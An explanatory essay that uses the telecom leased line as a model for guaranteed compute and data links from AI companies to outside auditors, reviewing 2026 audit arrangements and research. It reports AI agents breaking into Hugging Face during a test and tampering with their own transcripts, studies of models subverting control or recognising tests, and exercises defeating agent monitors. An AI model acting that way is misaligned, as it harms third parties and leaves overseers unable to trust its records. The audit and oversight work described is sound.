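# Guaranteed-capacity compute and data links between AI labs and auditors, on the model of the leased line

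## What is a leased line, and what does it guarantee?

A leased line is a private telecommunications circuit between two fixed places. A customer rents it from a telecoms operator under a contract that states how much data the circuit will carry and how reliably. The connection is always on, and nobody else may use its capacity. Banks, utilities, retail chains, public bodies and mobile phone networks rent such lines.

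Businesses first used leased lines to join the telephone switchboards of distant offices and, from the 1970s, to connect terminals to mainframe computers. Operators began replacing analogue circuits with digital ones in the same decade. The T1, a common American circuit, carried 1.544 million bits per second (Mbit/s). Operators now sell lines in large cities that carry 10 billion bits per second (Gbit/s) or more. Since the mid-1990s, firms have mostly used leased lines to connect to their internet providers, and more recently to data centres and cloud services.

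A similar arrangement might suit the oversight of advanced AI. An auditor, meaning any outside person or body that tests an AI company's models or checks its claims, needs access to systems that the company owns and runs. An audit link modelled on the leased line would reserve computing and data capacity for the auditor under stated guarantees. Nobody appears to have published a proposal in exactly this form, but the telecoms contract gives a fairly precise idea of what such guarantees could contain.

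The UK communications regulator reviews the leased-line market every few years, and Ofcom's *Promoting competition and investment in fibre networks* (2026) lists the usual features:

- two fixed ends
- equal capacity in both directions, which engineers call symmetry
- capacity that the customer does not have to compete for
- high availability, continuous monitoring, and fast installation and repair.

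Most leased lines run from a customer's site to an operator's network. Only a few run directly between two end users' sites, as an auditor's line into an AI company would.

### Contention and the committed rate

For connections to homes and small firms, the operator instead sells the same stretch of network to many customers and counts on them not all using it at once. Engineers call this competition for capacity contention and express it as a ratio.

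Suppose twenty customers share 100 Mbit/s, a ratio of 20 to 1. A customer alone on the line gets the full 100 Mbit/s. When all twenty are active, each gets 5 Mbit/s, assuming the operator divides the capacity evenly. If customers come and go independently and each is active a tenth of the time, someone who starts a download will find about two others active on average, and almost never all nineteen. This is why shared service is cheap and usually good enough. But the calculation doesn't hold when customers all need the line on the same evening for the same reason.

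The ratio alone is also a poor guide to speed. Fifty customers with 2 Mbit/s connections who share 2 Mbit/s have a ratio of 50 to 1, and so do a thousand such customers who share 40 Mbit/s. Two simultaneous downloads halve each other's speed in the small group, while up to twenty can run at full speed in the large one.

An uncontended 100 Mbit/s line delivers that speed whether or not the neighbours are busy, and the customer pays for the full capacity even when the line is idle.

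Some products combine a committed rate, which the supplier promises at all times, with a higher peak rate that the customer may reach when others are idle. Ofcom reports that the Ethernet Flex 1Gbit/s service from the British operator CityFibre has 200 Mbit/s of ring-fenced capacity each way. A customer who needs a guarantee should plan on 200 Mbit/s.

### What "dedicated" can mean

Ofcom's older *Business Connectivity Market Review* described leased lines as dedicated symmetric capacity between fixed locations. Ofcom's current definition is looser and includes both lines with unshared capacity and lines for which the operator reserves part of a shared capacity. The distinction has little effect on speed but matters more for security.

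Dark fibre is the most literal form of leased line. The operator supplies an optical fibre without any powered equipment, the customer attaches its own electronics at each end, and no one else uses the fibre. An operator can also divide a single fibre by wavelength, sending laser light of different colours down it. Each colour is a separate circuit of between 10 and 400 Gbit/s. A customer can then have a colour to itself while sharing the fibre, and the equipment that combines and separates the light, with other customers.

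Older digital circuits divide time into slots that recur in a fixed order. A T1 has 24 slots, and a customer's slot stays reserved even when the customer has nothing to send. Because no one else can use it, the guarantee is very firm, but the operator wastes a good deal of capacity to provide it.

Modern networks break data into packets, and the packets of many customers queue for the same links. This wastes much less capacity, but customers again have to compete for it. *Architecture of an IP/MPLS Network with Hardened Pipes* (Hao, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to give a time-slot guarantee on a packet network. The motive was commercial, as operators wanted to close their old time-slot networks to save money, but many enterprises insisted on time-slot circuits even where the same operators offered cheaper packet-based lines with guaranteed bandwidth. The document is informational,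 not an internet standard. Most of its authors worked for the equipment maker Huawei, and one worked for the Indian operator Bharti Airtel.

A "hard pipe", in their definition, has bandwidth that its user cannot exceed and other users cannot take. The operator splits its links' capacity between hard pipes and ordinary traffic. Both run through the same routers and cables, but the routers' hardware keeps them apart. The operator never sells more hard-pipe capacity than exists, and a central controller records how much remains on each link.

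In an example from Hao and colleagues, the first hop of one route has 1 Gbit/s reserved. The operator sells a line of 0.4 Gbit/s and another of 0.3 Gbit/s, which leaves 0.3 Gbit/s. A further order for 0.4 Gbit/s has to take another route. If no route has room, the operator looks for spare bandwidth to add to the reserved capacity. If there is none, it declines the order, since it could not otherwise keep its guarantee.

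British operators disagree about whether reserved capacity should count as a leased line. Some now reserve capacity for one customer, typically 1 Gbit/s each way, on a fibre network that also carries shared broadband. Vorboss, a leased-line specialist, told the regulator, Ofcom, that an unshared connection is more reliable and more secure. Ofcom still placed both kinds of service in the same market because it thought customers care more about speed, continuity and repair than about the underlying technology. But it accepted that a reserved-capacity service might be less secure, because the fibre is shared, and that some customers will still need their own circuit. It also agreed with VodafoneThree, another operator, that reserving capacity for one user leaves less for everyone else on the same fibre.

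A separate fibre is the only one of these forms that carries no one else's signals. Wavelengths, time slots, ring-fenced fibre and hard pipes guarantee capacity, but a customer who also wants secrecy has to encrypt its data or trust the operator's equipment.

### The service-level agreement

The service-level agreement is the part of the contract that sets measurable quality targets and what the supplier owes for missing them. Suppliers most often advertise their target for availability, the share of time the circuit works. Ofcom gives 99.99% availability or better, with repair in four to six hours, as an example of what leased-line suppliers offer.

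An availability of 99.9% allows the line to be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month | Downtime allowed in a 365-day year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes | 87 hours 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes | 53 minutes |

The period of measurement matters as much as the percentage. A supplier that promises 99.9% availability over a year can have a single outage of more than eight hours and still meet the target. The same outage would miss the target if the contract measured each month separately.

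The typical figures for availability and repair are also hard to reconcile. If a digger cuts the cable and engineers mend it in five hours, well within the usual repair time, the line has been down for nearly six times as long as 99.99% availability allows in a year. One ordinary fault is therefore enough to miss the availability target, unless the customer has a second line on a different route that takes over at once. Operators often sell a second line for this purpose.

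Agreements may also set targets for delay and loss. Delay, or latency, is the time data takes to cross the line. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass in a millisecond, so 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds roughly 5 milliseconds each way regardless of the contract, and the equipment adds more. On a shared network, delay also varies with the length of the queue, but reserved capacity largely prevents this variation. Loss is the share of data sent that never arrives.

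A supplier that misses a target normally owes the customer a service credit, which is a deduction from the rent. The credit gives the supplier a reason to fix faults quickly, but it can be much smaller than the customer's loss. If a line costs £350 a month and the agreement sets a credit of a tenth of the monthly rent (both figures are illustrative), the customer gets £35 back, however much business it lost during the outage.

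### How a customer tests a circuit

Customers can test a leased line's capacity, delay and loss. An engineer can attach a tester to one end of a new circuit, loop the far end back, send a known stream of data and measure what returns.

The best-known tests come from *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Interconnect Devices* (Bradner and McQuaid, 1999), which engineers usually call RFC 2544. It covers devices such as routers, and Bradner and McQuaid complained that the makers of these devices often used "smoke & mirrors" in their specifications. Ethernet is the most common technology for leased lines, and the tests use frames, the units in which Ethernet sends data.

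To measure throughput, the tester sends a set number of frames at a chosen rate and counts those that come out. If any are missing, it lowers the rate and tries again. Throughput is the fastest rate at which every frame gets through. To measure latency, the tester runs a stream at that rate for at least two minutes, marks one frame after the first minute and times its passage. The engineer reports the average of at least twenty such runs. To measure frame loss, the tester starts at the maximum rate and lowers it by no more than 10% at a time until two successive runs lose no frames. Another test measures the longest burst of closely spaced frames that the device can handle without dropping one.

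These tests work by overloading equipment, so they belong in a laboratory or on a circuit not yet in use. Bradner, Dubray and colleagues (2012) warned in *Applicability Statement for RFC 2544* that on a live network the overload would probably harm other users' traffic. The test-equipment maker EXFO describes RFC 2544 as the method of choice for starting up new Ethernet services, although it was not designed for that purpose.

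The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has since issued a method for testing new services, *Ethernet service activation test methodology* (2016), also known as Y.1564. It covers the configuration and performance of an Ethernet service before the customer takes it over. A summary on Encyclopedia.pub describes checks against the committed rate, then a longer "soaking" period in which the network must carry all its services under stress.

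Y.1564 is an out-of-service test, so it mainly shows how the circuit behaved on the day of handover. A customer can repeat it later only by taking its own traffic off the line. After handover, both sides depend on monitoring, which the supplier often runs.

### Why it costs more

According to Ofcom, the British network operator Openreach charges a wholesale price of £2,358 a year for a leased line with 1 Gbit/s in each direction, and £1,200 for a fibre broadband connection with 1 Gbit/s down and 220 Mbit/s up. The gap is wider at retail, where Virgin Media O2 advertises a 1 Gbit/s leased line at £358 a month and business broadband with the same download speed at £53.

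Part of the difference pays for faster repair, upload capacity and, in some cases, a fibre that serves one customer. The rest pays for the reservation itself, because the operator cannot sell an uncontended line's idle hours to anyone else. Extra speed costs little. Virgin Media O2 charges £312 for a leased line of 100 Mbit/s, so ten times the capacity adds only about 15% to the bill, which suggests that customers pay mostly for the connection and the guarantee.

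These are also prices in a regulated market, where Ofcom's *Non-pricing remedies* place obligations on Openreach because of its parent company's market power.

### What the contract leaves out

All of these promises concern how data travels from one end of the line to the other, not whether the data sent is true or complete.

The tests have the same limit. Bradner and McQuaid recommend that the tester check each received frame's length and, preferably, its serial number, so that the tester can report missing, duplicated or out-of-order frames. A set of false accounts would pass if its frames carried the right serial numbers. A log file with a week removed would also pass, because the tester can only count frames that somebody sent.

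Exclusive use of a leased line does not protect a customer from the party at the other end. This matters little to ordinary customers, because the two ends often belong to the same firm, or to firms that both want an accurate exchange, and they worry instead about a broken cable or a stranger listening in. It matters more to an auditor, because the AI company at the other end may have reasons to leave something out. An auditor would also control only one end when testing the line, whereas a firm testing a circuit between its own offices controls both.

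### Some terms from AI

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run the model. During training, the company periodically saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about four characters of English. As a model processes its input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, which researchers can study for clues to how it reaches its answers. The calculations run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs built for training and running AI models.

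Outsiders usually reach a model over the internet, through a service with a rate limit, which caps how many requests or tokens a user may send or receive in a given time. Unlike a committed rate, a rate limit does not guarantee any capacity, so a user with a high limit may still have no assurance of service at busy times. Some AI companies also sell reserved capacity.

An auditor's access varies in depth as well as volume. With black-box access, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access lets the auditor see or change some of the internals, such as certain activations, and white-box access covers all of them, including the weights. More capacity does not change the depth, so an auditor with black-box access sees only outputs even on a 10 Gbit/s circuit.

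## What access and capacity do outside auditors get now, and is capacity what they lack?

Outside auditors negotiate their terms with each AI company, and the terms vary a good deal. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let auditors work on their premises for days to months and gave them free use of models.

Auditors sometimes run short of capacity, but they complain more about short visits, restricted access and redacted reports. A guaranteed link would help with only some of these.

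### Depth, information and time

An AI company controls how far an auditor can see into a model, what information the auditor gets and how much time the auditor has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) treats these as separate aspects of access. Information includes details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Time before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, and the UK government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

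Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code calls for companies to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
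| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the auditor's results |

Capacity is not a separate aspect in this scheme, but Charnock and colleagues warn that auditors who can only test the public version of a model may hit rate limits that prevent them from running enough tests for a statistically significant result.

A low rate limit and a short visit both reduce the number of tests an auditor can run, which is the rate multiplied by the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, each run uses a million tokens, and the rate limit is 100,000 tokens a minute. In a week the auditor can complete about 1,000 runs, which leaves a 37% chance of never seeing the behaviour. Three weeks at the same rate, or one week at three times the rate, would cut that chance to 5%.

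### Testing before release

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo thinks this is too late because a company may use a model internally long before the public can, and some of the worst risks may arise in that period. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which an auditor cannot learn from the model alone, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

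OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved what they published. OpenAI offered all of them compensation, as payment or free use of its models, and never made payment depend on the results. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published also treat the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. A tester under such a contract would need permission even to tell readers how much access it had.

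OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss model is also a clear example of a capacity shortage. Before releasing the weights, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. It asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the experiments, because few organisations other than the major AI companies have the necessary infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the training process, but they were checking OpenAI's account of the experiments and had no results of their own to compare with it.

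METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, tried a broader approach early in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning models write out before they answer. It then wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

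Some engagements were narrower. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one staff member tried to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own. It also lists a similar exercise at OpenAI with two people. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities.

METR says it has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on its risk assessments. It says these companies have provided access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

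### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was under way, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The original plan was two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about how it had put together the data, and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

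The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including how the agents had organised themselves, why they joined the attack and how they tried to tamper with their own transcripts. OpenAI set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

OpenAI gave METR ample capacity. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for OpenAI's API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI also gave it unusually high rate limits, which the researchers needed because they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board, too much to read themselves.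 They describe the AI agents that did the analysis as often unreliable.

A rough calculation shows that the team needed computing capacity and that an ordinary office connection could have handled the data. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, at four bytes a token, the whole set would come to about 5 gigabytes, which a 1 Gbit/s leased line would carry in 42 seconds. But a model reading 100,000 tokens a minute would need nine days to read the set once, longer than the researchers spent at OpenAI. The average length and the reading rate are assumptions, but the gap is so wide that other plausible figures would lead to the same conclusion.

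More capacity would not have solved the other problems. The investigators could not query the main model involved in the break-in, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They could study what the model had done, but they couldn't test how it would behave under different conditions.

Six days was also short for a thorough investigation. In July, METR had published its view of what an investigation of such an incident should include, such as trying to trace the behaviour back to particular training runs and judging whether the company's fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that this could take weeks or months.

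OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that no redactions mattered to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. The private version for OpenAI had more than 100 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others.

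METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* disagreed and blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

### The September proposals

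In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they would accept embedded auditors, and some organisations published views on the terms.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. They want every frontier AI company to let embedded auditors assess its models, its serious incidents, and how it trains, deploys and oversees its systems. Their conditions include the following:

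- The company should not own or govern the auditor, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings. The auditor should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and allow them to report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Auditors should be open about their methods, their findings, the access they had and the terms they accepted, and companies should help them to be.

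These conditions concern whether the public can believe an auditor, and an auditor could meet all of them with very little computing power.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, puts more emphasis on time. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear routes for raising concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to raising a concern about capacity. Apollo fears that embedded auditing will achieve little if auditors lack access, have too few resources, or reach conclusions that have little influence on the company's decisions.

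OpenAI published its own principles, one of which is that the company should have time to fix problems before an auditor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### METR inside Anthropic

By then METR was already at Anthropic, where its staff worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

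METR calls this a "high-access" assessment, and it went well beyond testing a finished model. But the auditors did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main restriction was on what METR could publish. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the auditors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

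METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Readers can see the estimate and its uncertainty, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redaction right. Its staff read a private version of the company's report before writing *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

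### OpenAI's November pilot

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The auditors get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

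**Apollo Research** has the largest announced team. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic. The team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

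In its terms for Apollo's first stage, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI promises selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, and "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing". The quoted terms give no quantity, like a telecoms contract without a committed rate, so the two sides could easily disagree about how much compute is "needed".

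Apollo can publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores. METR will be able to query checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It can set its own priorities, but only for this run and within the agreed access and resources. A second assessment, of the monitoring systems, is planned.

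**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, with raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves each participating staff member beforehand. It pays for the compute and provides devices and workspace, but Transluce takes no fee.

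Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full findings. The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models.

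**Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It is further from an outside audit than the other three.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce expects broader and deeper access in a follow-up assessment early in 2027.

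Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, published on 4 December. Researchers from a group called Nightingale told EconoTimes that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### How much does an audit need?

These arrangements show what companies are willing to give, which may be more or less than an audit requires. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the requirement by simulating audits with different amounts of three resources:

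- **Model access** is how far into the model the auditor can see. At the lowest level the auditor sees only the output, and at the next the raw scores or probabilities behind it. After that come the activations of the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The auditor gets the last hidden layer first and then works back towards the input.
- **Data** is the number of queries that the auditor can send.
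- **Compute** is the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learns to carry out the audit. Its size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it.

For each combination of resources, the researchers trained probes on examples with known answers and scored the probes on new examples. They repeated this with several probe designs and kept the best score. They could then trace level curves, which join combinations that give equally good audits. Where a curve links high access and few queries to low access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries. Goyal and colleagues call such resources fungible.

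They applied the method to three tasks.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor wants to know | The gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | Whether the developer swapped in the model's response to some other input | Whether a reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
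| Queries allowed | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. The language models' names include their size, so Llama 70B has about 70 billion parameters.

#### Fairness

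If a classifier gives one group an average score of 0.70 and another 0.55, the fairness gap is 0.15. The researchers needed classifiers with many different gaps, so they rewarded a gap when training some and penalised it when training others. They trained 150 classifiers at each of 11 settings. They scored the probe by its average error in estimating the gap.

The number of queries and the probe size mattered more than access for this task. This is unsurprising because the gap is an average of outputs, which an auditor can estimate more accurately by collecting more outputs. In ordinary sampling, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 100 queries would give about a fifth of the error of 4 queries.

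#### Manipulation

The second task assumes a dishonest developer. An auditor might ask how a model scores an applicant from one group, and the developer might return a different applicant's score to make a biased model look fair. The probe takes one query and the reported response as input, and classifies whether the response is the model's actual answer to that query.

Access to the model's internals was decisive here, and the early hidden layers helped most. This matters for an audit link because the company controls the other end. An auditor who suspects the company of swapping answers would gain much more from seeing the model's internals than from sending queries faster.

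#### Lies

For lie detection, access to one hidden layer was crucial, and access to more layers mattered less. More queries and larger probes helped modestly. With types of lie that were not in the probes' training examples, larger probes still helped, but more access did not always help.

#### What the results can and cannot size

Goyal and colleagues suggest that if a company won't show an auditor the model's internals, the auditor can negotiate for more queries or compute instead. On their evidence, this is a reasonable trade for measuring fairness but a poor one for detecting manipulation.

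The results do not show how many accelerators a company should reserve for an auditor of a frontier model, because "compute" here means only the size of the probe. The largest probe for lie detection had 30,000 parameters, while the largest model it examined had 72 billion, over two million times as many. A laptop could train the probe. In a frontier audit, most of the computing goes into running the large models themselves, as the $400,000 of credits at OpenAI suggests. These experiments include that computing only under the number of queries, but a few thousand long agent runs need far more of it than a few thousand single replies.

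The scores are also a lower bound, because someone with a better probe design or a different method might score higher with the same resources.

A white-box audit of this size needs a modest amount of data. If 3,000 replies from Llama 70B average 500 tokens, and each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each, one layer's activations come to about 25 gigabytes. A 1 Gbit/s line would carry that in a little over three minutes, and all 80 layers in less than four and a half hours. Limited link capacity would therefore be a weak reason for a company to refuse to share activations on this scale.

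### Which complaints could a guaranteed link relieve?

Auditors have reported or feared capacity shortages, including rate limits on public models, a lack of the large-company infrastructure that some experiments need, and too few resources for embedded teams. But in the embedded arrangements of 2026, the companies paid for compute or supplied free tokens, and those auditors' published complaints are mostly about things other than capacity.

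This capacity was a favour, and the next investigator may not get it. METR describes its rate limits at OpenAI as unusual. A committed rate would make such capacity an entitlement. It would probably most help auditors who work from outside the company and depend on the same rate-limited service as everyone else. There are many more potential auditors of this kind than a company could embed, and they can be more independent.

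A standing link could partly relieve auditors' shortage of time. An auditor who is already connected does not have to wait for an invitation after an incident or set up again for each new model. If the contract covered checkpoints, the auditor could start testing during training instead of in the last week before release. This would also suit the continuous assessment GovAI recommends.

But a link does not provide more staff. The Hugging Face team had more material than three researchers could read, and a faster supply of transcripts would have made this worse. Auditors also need time from the company's staff to answer questions and arrange secure access. Charnock and colleagues treat this as one of the main burdens of wider access and suggest that companies appoint a liaison.

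A guaranteed-capacity link would do little to deepen auditors' access. The investigators at OpenAI could not query the main model because OpenAI did not allow it, and Transluce will see a handful of models because that is what it negotiated. Capacity becomes a constraint only after the company has given permission. For instance, an auditor who is allowed to retrain a model to test its worst behaviour still needs accelerators to do so.

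Limits on what auditors can publish are the most consistent restriction in the 2026 arrangements, and more capacity would not loosen them. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic but could publish only a minority of the evidence it found most useful. Giving auditors more confidential data might even widen the gap between what they know and what the public can check.

A guaranteed link could also help with the auditor's dependence on being invited back. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its terms. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard cannot address how the prospect of future access influences a current evaluation. An auditor may soften a report for fear that the company will not ask again.

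METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies. While drafting the Hugging Face report, its researchers were aware that they might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future. METR says this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

A link under a multi-year contract that the company could not cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce this pressure, but the pressure would return as renewal approached.

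## What would a guaranteed-capacity link to an auditor consist of?

A leased line only has to carry data, but an audit link would also need computing power at the far end, because someone has to run the model before there are any results to send back. Most features of a leased line still have a rough equivalent in an audit link.

| Leased line | Audit link |
|---|---|
| Two fixed ends | The auditor's workplace, and a named set of the company's models and records |
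| Dedicated circuit | Reserved accelerators and a separate endpoint |
| No contention | No queueing behind customers or the company's own researchers |
| Always connected | Access that continues between releases |
| Committed rate | Tokens per second, accelerator-hours, and a maximum delay before the auditor can use a new checkpoint |
| Symmetry | Separate allowances for what the auditor sends in and takes out |
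| Service-level agreement | Targets for availability and notice of changes, with a right to test them |

No AI company appears to offer all these terms together, but audit researchers have asked for some of them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for permissive rate limits, enough computing power to repeat tests, and technical support from the company. GovAI lists high rate limits among the things an embedded auditor might need, but neither source gives figures.

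### Reserved machines and a separate endpoint

"Dedicated" could mean machines that run only the auditor's work, like a dark fibre that carries one customer's signals. It could also mean a guaranteed share of a larger cluster, like ring-fenced capacity on a shared fibre. A share is enough to send questions to a model, but an auditor who wants to retrain the model or record its activations will probably need whole machines, because these jobs require a separate copy of the model or changes to the software that runs it.

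An endpoint is the network address to which software sends requests for a model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a system can behave differently with the same weights if the company changes its filters, its standing instructions to the model, the tools the model can use, or the rules that route requests between models. On a separate endpoint, the auditor could hold these settings constant and switch off the filters to see what the model does without them. The auditor would still need the public service for comparison, since that is what users get.

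### Who else is in the queue?

An auditor competes for accelerators with paying customers and the company's own researchers. Shared capacity works worst when they are all busiest at once, which may happen shortly before a release, when the researchers are finishing their tests and the auditor has a deadline.

Commercial services usually give evaluation low priority. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Priority and Flex inference service tiers* (2025) recommends the cheap Flex tier for non-urgent work such as model evaluations. AWS rates the risk of throttling, or slowing down a customer's requests, as high on that tier. This is reasonable for a customer comparing products, but it would not suit an auditor with two weeks before a release.

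Giving auditors the same access as employees would not solve the problem either. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded auditors to have the same systems, data and tools as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. If those employees have to wait for accelerators, so would the auditor. An uncontended link would therefore give an auditor better access to accelerators than staff have, which a company might find harder to accept than equal access.

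### Access between releases

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that pace, an auditor who is connected only for 14 days of testing before each release is disconnected 87% of the time.

Gomez and colleagues also argue that findings about a model go out of date faster than findings about the company's governance, because people keep discovering new ways around a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would check the things that change faster more often. Governance might need a review once or twice a year, and a training run or an incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on what changes fastest, such as a system's settings and its responses to requests. A standing link would be most useful for this monitoring.

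A contract for standing access could set a low committed rate for routine monitoring and let the auditor raise it at short notice before a release or after an incident, so the link would not need full capacity all year. The notice period would matter as much as the rate, because the company would have to take accelerators away from other work to meet the request.

### What should the committed rate count?

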